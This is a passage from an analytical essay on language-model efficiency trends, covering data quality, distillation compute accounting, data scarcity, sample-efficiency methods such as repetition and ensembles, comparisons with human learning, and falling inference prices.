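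They trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination and budget they looked for the best division of compute between model size and tokens, and they used the same tokenizer and passage length throughout. Loss would not have been a fair measure, because a model does better on text that resembles its own training data. They used OLMES instead, a set of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. The compute-equivalent gains at 10¹⁹ FLOP were as follows:

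| What changed | Gain, 2019–2025 | Gain per year | Range of one standard deviation, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0× | 1.51× | 1.45–1.57× |
| Recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× | 1.19–1.29× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

The 15× follows from the yearly rate, since 1.57⁶ ≈ 15. But multiplying the separate gains gives 12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44×, three times as much. This is awkward for Patel and Han's claim that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. They base the claim on all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, to which they fitted the formula

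score = average + effect of recipe + effect of corpus

The formula explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. The remaining 12 percent includes both interactions and noise, which can't be separated because there was only one training run for each combination.

The good fit is compatible with the missing factor of three for two reasons. Effects that add in test scores multiply in compute only if every tenfold increase in compute raises scores by the same amount, whatever the recipe and corpus. The 88 percent also describes the fit across the whole grid, while the joint gain depends on the combination of the newest recipe and the newest corpus. An interaction there could be large without changing the overall fit much.

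Some of the shortfall could arise if the new recipe helps less in smaller training runs. With all three gains measured against the 2019 combination at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the new recipe matches it with 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on the old corpus, but with only 6.7 × 10¹⁷ on the new one. The joint gain is therefore measured with a smaller run, where such a recipe would contribute less. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined several architecture changes.

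Patel and Han's results therefore show that developers can benefit from a better corpus without a particular recipe, but the results don't justify multiplying the two rates. Multiplying them would give 1.87× a year instead of 1.57×, a difference that would compound to almost sixfold over ten years.

The share of the gain credited to data also depends on the order of the changes. Patel and Han say that data contributed 3.24 times as much as recipes, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data account for 92 percent of the joint gain if the corpus is updated first and 52 percent if the recipe is updated first. Data contribute more than recipes in either order, though perhaps only slightly.

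The result also depends on the choice of tests. The Pile, a corpus from 2020 that includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The ranking might well be different on a coding test.

An efficiency gain of 1.57× a year means a halving time of about 18 months, far longer than the eight months estimated from catalogues. Patel and Han attribute the difference partly to the small scale of their experiment, which would miss improvements that matter mainly in large runs or with long documents. They also left out better tokenizers, synthetic data and material that companies buy from experts. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that data contributed 8× and the learning algorithm 5×. Patel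 and Han's split is close to this, which makes his account more credible.

### Who pays for the teacher?

Distillation improves the data by adding information to each token. In ordinary training, a model learns only which word appeared. In distillation, a student model also learns the probability that a teacher model gave to every alternative. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, give the example of predicting the missing last word of "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful". The teacher, Google's language model BERT, assigns the highest probabilities to "day" and "life" but gives some probability to many other sensible words, so the student can learn about all of them from one sentence.

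DistilBERT has 40 percent fewer parameters than BERT and kept 97 percent of its performance, scoring 77.0 on nine language tests compared with BERT's 79.5. The claim that it needed only 3 percent of BERT's compute is doubtful. Sanh and colleagues do not report BERT's compute. They compare DistilBERT with RoBERTa, a later model trained for much longer. DistilBERT trained for about 90 hours on 8 chips and RoBERTa for a day on 1,024 chips, so DistilBERT used 2.9 percent as many chip-hours. If the 3 percent comes from this comparison, the saving relative to BERT was probably well below thirtyfold.

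Whatever the exact figure, it leaves out the compute needed for the teacher model. DistilBERT also started with half the trained layers of its teacher, BERT. When Sanh and colleagues gave it random starting weights instead, its score fell by 3.7 points. Removing the teacher's probabilities from its training lowered the score by 3.0 points, while removing the ordinary task of predicting missing words lowered it by only 0.3.

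Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out how the accounting changes the result. With the usual approximation for FLOP per token, their formula for the full cost becomes

total compute ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and D_S are the student's parameters and training tokens, and N_T and D_T are the teacher's. The terms give the compute for training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters is trained on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 140 billion. Training the student takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is what a catalogue would normally record. Running the teacher adds 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP and training it adds 5.9 × 10²¹, so the total compute is 13 times the recorded figure.

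Busbridge and colleagues trained student and teacher models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters to find out when distillation is more efficient than ordinary training. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training with the same total compute always gives a lower loss. If the teacher already exists or has other uses, distillation is more efficient, but only up to an amount of compute that grows with the student's size. A better teacher can also make a student worse if the teacher is too far ahead of it.

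Distillation saves compute mainly by reusing the results of compute already used to train a stronger model. A company that can obtain the stronger model's outputs therefore needs less compute itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cautiously estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar performance several-fold. It gives the example of Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with 6 times fewer tokens, though other improvements also contributed.

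Better data can reduce the compute needed for a single test by much more. After DeepSeek trained models from the Qwen2.5 series on outputs from its reasoning model R1, the models needed orders of magnitude less pre-training compute to reach a given score on competition mathematics, but only several times less on difficult science questions. Very small models still scored far below R1. On AIME, another mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, while the trained model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

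The same accounting problem applies to synthetic data, because the compute used to train and run the teacher model that writes the text rarely appears in the total for the model trained on it. If developers rely more each year on text from stronger models, the compute requirements listed in a catalogue will fall faster than the compute needed to reach the same performance from scratch. A forecast of how capable the best models will be therefore has to include the teacher's compute.

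### Would larger models gain as much?

Patel and Han doubt that their result holds for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so useless text takes up room it needs for other things, while a large model may be able to absorb poor text along with the good. Patel and Han could not test this because their biggest runs used nearly 60,000 times less compute than Gopher did in 2021.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence that data quality still matters in larger training runs. Ten ways of preparing data ranked in nearly the same order for models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.98), and the order was similar even at 412 million (0.84). Their final model used about 10,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest and still performed well for the amount it used. But a stable ranking doesn't show that the gain from better data stays equally large,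 and 7 billion parameters is small compared with leading models.

Strict filtering also becomes less practical as models grow. Li and colleagues' full procedure reduced 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 190 billion parameters, using about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A larger run would have to repeat the text or include worse documents. Companies that train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter reach this limit with much less compute. Patel and Han expect many repetitions to do more harm than somewhat lower average quality.

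The experiment probably also understates the value of work on models. Much of that work made large training runs possible by preventing sudden failures during training or reducing the memory a model needs. A fix for a problem that occurs only in runs with thousands of chips brings no measurable gain in a run without that problem. A large run using the old recipe might never finish, in which case the compute-equivalent gain would have no finite value. The 3.7× gain for recipes is therefore a poor guide to how much they have contributed to the largest models.

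The gains from filtering are limited. Most of the corpora that Patel and Han compared are selections from Common Crawl. If a tenth of the tokens in a corpus are useful for a task, even a perfect filter can raise the useful share only tenfold, from 10 to 100 percent. After that, progress has to come from new text or from learning more from each token. The supply of human text is also limited, so the value of synthetic data and expert material matters for any long forecast, but Patel and Han did not measure either. They relay a suggestion from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that finding better data is well suited to automation, because an AI system can test many corpora on small models and keep whichever works best.

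## How much data learning needs, and how that has changed

Once developers have selected the best text on the web, they can get more from data only by finding new text or learning more from the text they have. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows 3 percent a year, while pre-training compute grows fourfold. If developers increase model size and data in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, four times the compute requires twice as many tokens. A training set that doubles every year would grow about 16,000-fold by 2040, so a forecast that far ahead has to allow for a shortage of text.

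Nobody has established a yearly rate of improvement in sample efficiency for language models. The eight-month estimate doesn't separate gains in sample efficiency from improvements in the training text.

### When the text runs out

The best-known estimates of the supply come from Pablo Villalobos and his colleagues at Epoch AI. The first version of their paper *Will we run out of data?* (2022) projected that training sets would use up high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Epoch AI's dashboard of trends gave a date near 2040, which covered only text written by people, as Epoch explained in a forum discussion. Its staff did not expect data to hold back progress as much as compute would, because they thought synthetic text and better sample efficiency would make up for a shortage. They described this as intuition more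 than rigorous research.

In the 2024 revision, Villalobos and his colleagues stopped treating high-quality text as a separate stock, partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved as useful as curated collections. They estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, and projected that training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032. That is later than their earlier date for high-quality text, but about a decade sooner than their earlier date near 2040.

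The first year of that range has now arrived. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites 2026 as the year training sets would match the stock, but this is only the early end of the 2024 projection. Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the training sets of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The upper part of his estimate overlaps with the estimated stock, although such totals can include synthetic and repeated text. Companies don't publish the breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much human text remains unused.

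Good text can run short well before all text does, because strict filters like Li and colleagues' discard nearly everything on the web. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the constraint is even tighter for mathematics, computer code and languages with few written sources.

### How far a larger model can replace data

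Larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so one response to a shortage is to build bigger models. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, usually called the Chinchilla formula, gives a limit to how much this can save:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The last two terms are the extra losses due to limited model size and limited data. Suppose a developer has divided a fixed training budget in the best way. Because compute is about 6ND, increasing N by 1 percent then means reducing D by about 1 percent. At the best division, the gain from the first change equals the harm from the second, which gives

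α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together are 1 + β/α times the data term. With infinitely many parameters, the size term disappears. The data term can then grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss returns to its old level. Since the data term is proportional to D^(−β), the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of at most about 8.5. A 2024 replication by Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to the original experiments and found exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which lower that limit to about 7.

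This limit assumes that the model starts with the best division of compute between parameters and data, but many models don't. Kim and colleagues note that developers now train some models on around 2,000 tokens per parameter instead of the usual 20, to make them cheaper to run. If a model has a tenth of the best number of parameters and ten times the data, its loss comes mostly from its small size. By the same formula, an infinitely large model could match it with 160 to 200 times less data. The possible savings from size alone are therefore much larger when the comparison starts from a small, heavily trained model.

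The formula also assumes that the model sees each token once. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, lists three situations it cannot represent properly. The formula treats a repeated example as if it were new. Its predicted loss keeps rising as the data shrink, when it should level off at the loss of an uninformed guess. And it has no term for overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and gets worse on new text. An enormous model trained on little text is especially prone to this, so an ordinary training method might not get near the calculated limit.

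However, the exponents and constants describe one training method applied to one kind of text. The calculation doesn't rule out an algorithm that learns more from each token, or one that uses extra compute for something other than more parameters.

### Reading the same text again

Repetition is the simplest such method. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), trained about 400 models to find out how much a repeated token is worth. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

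D_eff = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of additional passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes (R = 3) are equivalent to one pass over about 3.7 times as much distinct text, so repeated text is nearly as useful as fresh text at that point. Sixteen passes are equivalent to about 10.5 times as much, and the limit is 16 times, however many passes are made.

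The formula's main weakness is that more repetition always helps, if only slightly. In practice it eventually does harm. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and added a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is

P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. It grows with each extra pass and with the size of the model relative to the distinct text. The recommendations that follow from it are quite different. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the plain Chinchilla formula recommends a model with 700 million parameters and ten passes, which reached a perplexity of 20.4. The formula with the penalty recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model reached 17.7. Following the Chinchilla recommendation with half the compute had given 19.0, so doubling the budget had made the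 result worse.

A similar limit appears outside language. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026), a study of classifying particle collisions, found that the benefit of repeating data is bounded and that adding parameters stops helping above a certain model size.

### Fixed data and unlimited compute

Kim and colleagues asked how much more a model could learn from a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of filtered web text and trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, far larger than would normally suit so little text. Their baseline was ordinary training with the best number of passes over the text and the best model size. With this training, larger models soon stopped doing better, and the one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million.

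Much stronger regularisation fixed this. Regularisation means any technique that discourages memorisation. The one used here, weight decay, shrinks the weights a little at every step. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual strength. Loss then kept falling as the models grew, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the baseline would with 2.09 times the data. Extrapolating to an infinitely large model raised that factor only slightly, to 2.29.

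Ensembles gave a larger gain. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text. The models start from different random weights and tend to pick up different patterns, so combining them corrects some of their individual errors. Three models with 300 million parameters each beat the calculated limit for a single model of any size. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each improved data efficiency by a factor of 3.75, and extrapolating both the size and the number of models to infinity gave a factor of 5.17.

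The 3.75 is the safer of the two numbers, because the 5.17 comes from fitting one curve to the endpoints of others. Kim and colleagues found similar savings with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the factor would stay constant beyond that. But leading models are trained on thousands of times more text, so applying the factor to them is a long extrapolation. Running an ensemble takes as much computation as running all its members. Distillation removes most of that extra computation. A single 300-million-parameter student kept 83 percent of the improvement from an ensemble of eight.

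In a test closer to commercial practice, the researchers continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on mathematical text. Eight models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests. One model trained in the standard way on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. They report this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data. However, about half of the improvement over standard training on 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches and repeated passes, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens had neither.

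The baseline matters even more in the NanoGPT Slowrun, where contestants get 100 million tokens of FineWeb and unlimited compute, and the lowest loss wins. In March 2026, Q Labs, which runs the contest, announced a tenfold data saving with an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) then raised the saving to 12.9-fold in *q0*.

Their method gets many different models out of a few long training runs. The learning rate repeatedly rises and falls, and they save a copy of the model at the end of each cycle, when it has settled. Each new copy learns partly from the predictions of the one before it. They use a small amount of unseen text to set each copy's weight in the average. The method matched a standard ensemble's tenfold saving with about 56 passes in total, compared with the ensemble's 256. With 256 passes, its own saving rose to about 12 times. Extending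 training to 960 passes raised that figure by less than one.

The reference models are versions of Karpathy's nanochat, and they do badly at 100 million tokens, with a loss of 4.73. The Slowrun model reached 3.80 after a single ordinary pass and 3.37 after four. On the contest's conversion scale, those losses correspond to savings of about 2.3 and 4.0 times. A good part of the tenfold saving therefore comes from a better-suited model and a few repetitions, and everything after the fourth pass adds only a further factor of about 2.5. Kim and colleagues included tuned repetition in their baseline, so their fivefold saving may be closer to the Slowrun's tenfold saving than it looks.

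| Method | Distinct tokens | Data saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large model, strong weight decay | 200 million | 2.1× (2.3× extrapolated) | Ordinary training, tuned size and passes |
| Ensemble of large models | 200 million | 3.75× (5.2× extrapolated) | The same |
| Eight models, continued training on mathematics | 4 billion | 17.5× | One model, standard settings |
| Slowrun, ensemble with 256 passes in total | 100 million | 10× | Nanochat models |
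| Slowrun, *q0* with 960 passes in total | 100 million | 12.9× | Nanochat models |

All of these methods use more compute to save data. The Slowrun ensemble made 256 passes over 100 million tokens, processing 25.6 billion in total, to match a reference model trained on 1 billion. It needed a tenth of the text but, for models of equal size, roughly 26 times the compute. Most of the other literature measures efficiency by compute, and by that measure the ensemble is much less efficient.

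Developers therefore have little reason to use ensembles until compute is very plentiful relative to text. Baron and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Slowrun, fitted rules for choosing model size, passes, weight decay and number of models together. With 100 million tokens and 10²⁰ FLOP, their settings gave a perplexity 14 percent lower than the best that earlier rules could achieve. They estimate that training a second model becomes worthwhile at about

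1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9 FLOP

For 100 million tokens this is about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, several thousand times what a single pass with a model of the usual size would take. For 10 trillion tokens it is about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, still more than 2,000 times the usual amount. If the amount of text stayed fixed and compute grew fourfold a year, it would take between five and six years to get from the usual amount of compute to this one. The rule comes from experiments with at most 400 million tokens, so the exact figure is not very reliable, but it suggests that the largest savings will matter only some years after text becomes scarce.

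If demand for text doubles every year, a one-time fivefold saving also postpones a shortage by only a little over two years, and a 12.9-fold saving by under four. Sample efficiency would have to keep improving every year to prevent a shortage until 2040. The experiments since 2025 are too recent, and their baselines too different, to show whether it will.

### Adding text written by models

Developers can also use a model to rewrite their existing text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, started with 200 million real tokens and had an outside model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, write up to 32 new versions of each document. Mixing these with the originals made training 1.48 times as data-efficient. Joining all versions of a document into one long text raised this to 1.64 times, and inserting explanations between the parts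 of the original raised it to 1.80 times.

These savings don't count the data used to train the outside model, which was far more than 200 million tokens. The researchers argue that the benefit is not purely distillation and expect the method to work with a generator trained on the same text, but they could not feasibly train a capable generator on so little data.

Purely synthetic data have done less well. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested training a model on synthetic data before natural language. When real text was scarce and total compute was fixed, spending any of that compute on synthetic data gave a worse result than spending it on more passes over the real text.

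### Learning from a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual research competition that began in 2023, limits training data to amounts based on human development. Contestants train models on 10 million or 100 million words, and the larger amount is about what a child encounters by early adolescence. Much of the text is transcribed speech, including speech addressed to children. The tests cover grammar, language understanding and how models generalise.

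According to the organisers' report on the first contest, the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. They used an improved version of BERT, which learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of each gap. Many contestants tried to imitate childhood by presenting simple text first, mostly without success. In the second contest, entries that used more compute tended to score higher. In 2025 the organisers limited training to ten passes through the data.

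BabyLM shows that 100 million words are enough for a model to learn much of English grammar. Large models need trillions of words mainly for other abilities, such as recalling facts, and BabyLM's tests require little factual knowledge. BabyLM also doesn't produce a single data-saving factor like those from Kim and colleagues or the Slowrun.

### Games and the cost of experience

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, so its data are its own experiences. This field has something closer to a measured trend. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021), Florian Dorner used published learning curves to measure how much experience successive algorithms needed to reach the same score. The amount needed had halved about every 10 to 18 months on Atari video games, and in as little as 5 months on some simulated robot-control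 tasks.

Later work mostly uses Atari 100k, a test that gives a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. That is about two hours of play per game, similar to the practice time of the human tester whose scores serve as the reference. EfficientZero (Ye and colleagues, 2021) was the first program to exceed the human reference on average under this limit. It learns to predict how a game will respond and plans by testing moves against those predictions, so it can learn more from each real action. Its typical score was close to that of the 2015 version of DQN, which had needed 500 times as much play. Averaged over the time between the two programs, the play needed for that score halved about every nine months.

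Part of that gain came from choosing a different goal. The creators of DQN could easily simulate more games, so they had little reason to limit how many it played. In 2019, van Hasselt and colleagues showed that Rainbow, an existing descendant of DQN, became far more sample-efficient when they only changed its settings so that it learned more often from stored experience. It then beat a newer method designed for scarce data. Researchers can often make quick gains like this when they first work on a neglected measure, and the recent savings in language modelling may be of the same kind.

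*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) also reached human-level scores on Atari 100k, without EfficientZero's planning. It used a larger network, many more updates per action, stronger weight decay and periodic partial resets of the weights. This combination closely resembles what Kim and colleagues later found for text. EfficientZero V2 (2024) raised the average score to about 240 percent of the human reference, from about 190 percent for the original. Both versions used the same two hours of play, so the higher score doesn't translate directly into a data saving. In some games, the programs also remain well below the human score despite the high average.

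The games are also simple, and scores on them are weak evidence about the reinforcement learning that companies use to train language models. Patel notes that in a common method the model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice.

### The comparison with people

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million between birth and adulthood. A model trained on 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens is trained on 50,000 to 500,000 times as much. He concludes that people learn on a different scaling curve from current models. He doubts that AI has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and thinks companies have mainly widened the range of their data.

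Sample efficiency is usually defined as the data needed to reach a fixed level of performance, but this ratio compares learners with different abilities. A large model can reproduce facts from thousands of fields and write in dozens of languages, which no adult can do after 200 million words. Patel's examples of single skills are better comparisons. In one, a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting the previous 16 years as training, he writes, developers of self-driving cars have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. He gives no source for this estimate, which would mean at least 90 million hours of driving if data are counted in waking hours.

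He also considers three explanations that would make the gap less significant. One is that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training, so a newborn doesn't start from nothing. Patel replies that the human genome is far too small to hold a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, while the largest models take up terabytes. The genome would actually fit in less than 1 gigabyte, at two bits for each of its 3 billion letters. He thinks evolution found good settings and learning goals, but that people still acquire knowledge during their lives.

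The size of the genome limits how much knowledge people can inherit, but a short description of a good learning procedure could still save an enormous amount of data. If evolution supplied such a procedure, the comparison with human learning suggests that much more sample-efficient algorithms are possible and can be described compactly. It doesn't show how hard they are to find, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to produce one.

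Patel adds that evolution cannot explain why models need so many examples for each new skill after pre-training. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. But models can learn some things quickly from material in their prompt. Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 describes giving the model a grammar book and a word list for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. This only partly answers Patel's point, because the model loses what it learned once the prompt is gone, unless developers train it on that material.

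A second explanation is that people learn from their senses as well as from words. Patel accepts that counting everything a child sees, hears and feels might bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people who are born blind or deaf are just as intelligent, and deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in fewer words than his estimate. He infers from this that sensory data are not what makes people intelligent.

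That inference goes too far, because blind people still hear and touch, deaf people still see, and both act on the world and observe the results. Their abilities show that no one of these senses is essential, but not that a child could do without all of them. Counting sensory input as 10 to 100 billion tokens reduces the gap with models trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens to between 100 and 10,000 times. But how to convert sights and sounds into tokens is largely a matter of choice, so this range is no more certain than the original one.

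The third explanation is that the brain is larger than today's models, and larger models learn from less data. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, while Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse corresponds to a parameter, the brain is 20 times larger. Patel answers with the infinite-parameter calculation, which he rounds to a tenfold saving in data. Under the Chinchilla formula, making a model 20 times larger reduces the data it needs by a factor of only about 4.5, if the model starts with the best division of compute between parameters and data.

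This is his strongest reply if data is measured in words, since even the 200-fold limit for small, heavily trained models is far below 50,000. It is weaker if sensory input counts, because the lower end of the remaining gap then falls within that limit. Either way, the calculation applies to a single model trained in the standard way. Kim and colleagues' ensembles did better than their estimate for an infinitely large single model, so changing the method can produce gains that adding size cannot. The gains measured so far are several-fold rather than thousands-fold.

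## Prices and the laboratories' own figures

Most of the experiments so far used small models. Outsiders have two other kinds of evidence about the systems people use. Companies charge for access, so anyone can track the price of a given level of performance. Companies also publish a few figures about their own progress, and in 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers examine many that it doesn't publish. This evidence covers the most advanced systems, but it also reflects many factors other than algorithmic efficiency.

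### Taking a price decline apart

Providers charge by the token. In an early study of these prices, Epoch AI found that the price per token of a model with a given test score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score. But price per token is misleading for reasoning models, which write many more tokens before they answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated the cost of running a whole test. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, taken from archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. Their tests were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix bugs in real software.

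For each test they fitted the formula

log(price) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × t

where t is the date in years and logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. The coefficient b₂ gives the yearly change in price for models with the same score. The main fits include only models on the price-performance frontier, which means that no earlier model had both a better score and a lower price.

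| Test | Models | Fall in price per year | 90% interval | After the hardware deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | All on the frontier | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× | 3.7× |
| GPQA Diamond | Open-weight, on the frontier | 4.6× | 2.2–9.6× | 3.2× |
| GPQA Diamond | Open-weight, no filter | 1.2× | 0.6–2.4× | 0.85× |
| AIME | All on the frontier | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× | 8.2× |
| AIME | Open-weight, on the frontier | 4.7× | 1.9–11.3× | 3.3× |
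| AIME | Open-weight, no filter | 2.7× | 1.4–5.2× | 1.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified | All on the frontier | 4.7× | 0.7–32× | 3.3× |

The paper's estimate that algorithms become about 3× more efficient each year comes from the two rows for open-weight models on the frontier, with one deduction for profit margins and another for hardware.

Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download. Many companies host them, and Gundlach and colleagues assume that competition keeps their prices close to the cost of running them. Prices of closed models can also fall because the owner accepts a smaller margin. Dividing the fall in price for all models by the fall for open-weight ones should therefore isolate the effect of shrinking margins. This effect is about 1.2× a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5× on AIME. The two figures should be about equal, because a company charges the same price per token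 whichever test its customers run. The difference is probably partly noise, or closed models may have improved faster at mathematics. Hosts of open-weight models may also have cut their own margins, in which case competition also accounts for some of the remaining 4.6× or 4.7×.

The hardware deduction has a small arithmetic problem. The team multiplied each figure by 0.7 because they took the cost of a fixed amount of computing to fall by 30 percent a year. But according to the title of the source they cite, performance per dollar improves by around 30 percent a year, which would mean dividing by 1.3 instead. That would raise the two estimates from 3.2× and 3.3× to about 3.5× and 3.6×, a minor change given the width of the intervals.

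The choice of models matters much more. Without the frontier filter, the results for open-weight models drop to 0.85× and 1.9×, and the first would mean that algorithms got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues defend the filter by arguing that a sensible customer picks the cheapest model that is good enough, and that developers of the other models were often aiming at something else, such as speed. The filter is reasonable for measuring how fast the best available price falls, but it treats early and late models differently. A mediocre early model stays in the sample because there are few earlier models to compare it with, while an equally mediocre late one is excluded, and this alone can make prices appear to fall faster. The 3× describes the best-value models and probably overstates how much the typical developer improved.

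The sample also counts a model again whenever its price changes, so the 138 prices for GPQA Diamond belong to 93 models. A lower price for an unchanged model can reflect cheaper chips, better software for running it, or a thinner margin, but it is not evidence of better training.

Gundlach and colleagues support their estimate with an experiment that held hardware fixed and found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025, but that is only about 1.8× a year. When they grouped models by score on GPQA Diamond, the price of the lowest group fell by 1.7× a year, which matches the experiment better than their estimate does. The price of the highest group fell by 31× a year, so any single rate depends heavily on which levels of performance it includes.

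### Thirteen times cheaper a year, but slowing

A larger study from Epoch AI, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), found a faster decline. It measured the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. From 2023 on, that cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter. At that rate, about 8 percent of the original cost (0.53⁴) is left after a year, which means the cost falls by a factor of about 13 a year.

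Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, illustrate this with the price of scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents, according to *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, an account of the study in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. The price fell 750-fold, or more than 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average.

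Roodman and Bye also compare AI with older technologies, and estimate that its price has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. The comparison favours AI because its record is short. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the AI series starts in 2023 and that the earlier part of the curve is an extrapolation, while the battery series covers 33 years. Few technologies get cheaper at a steady pace for decades, so the average decline over three good years will usually be faster than the average over a technology's whole history.

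There are already signs of a slowdown. Yeniçağ reports that across the five tests the decline started at 66 percent a quarter and was down to 32 percent after two years. In yearly terms,

1 / 0.34⁴ ≈ 75× at the start

1 / 0.68⁴ ≈ 4.7× two years later

The newspaper doesn't say whether the two years run from 2023 or from the day a model first reached each score. If they run from 2023, price declines are slowing across the whole field. If they run from the first success, the price of each new capability falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so the average rate depends on how many of the scores in the sample are recent. The second reading would also explain why Gundlach and colleagues found the fastest declines at the highest scores. On some tests the cost stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, so a rate for any one quarter isn't very reliable.

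Under both readings, extrapolating the average is unsafe. Over the fourteen years to late 2040, 13× a year compounds to about 4 × 10¹⁵, while 4.7× a year compounds to about 2 × 10⁹. Even the lower figure holds only if the slowdown stops now. Measured in logarithms, the later rate is 36 percent of the earlier one. If the rate kept shrinking to 36 percent of its previous value every two years, a fixed score would become only about 20 times cheaper in total. Nobody has shown that the slowdown will continue in this way, and two rates are not enough to establish a curve. The data are nearly useless for a forecast to 2040 because they are compatible with a further price decline of anywhere from twentyfold to billions-fold.

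One can also apply the deductions from *The Price of Progress* to these figures. If hardware improves by 1.3× a year and shrinking margins account for a further 1.2× to 2.5×, that leaves 4× to 8× of the 13× for algorithms, and only 1.5× to 3× of the recent 4.7×. These estimates are rough because the deductions come from other models, other tests and a different period.

### Cheap answers and cheap training

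Prices reflect the compute needed to run a model, while the catalogues of language models measure the compute needed to train one. These can change at different rates, and one can even rise while the other falls, so the 3× a year from prices does not confirm the similar rate from the catalogues.

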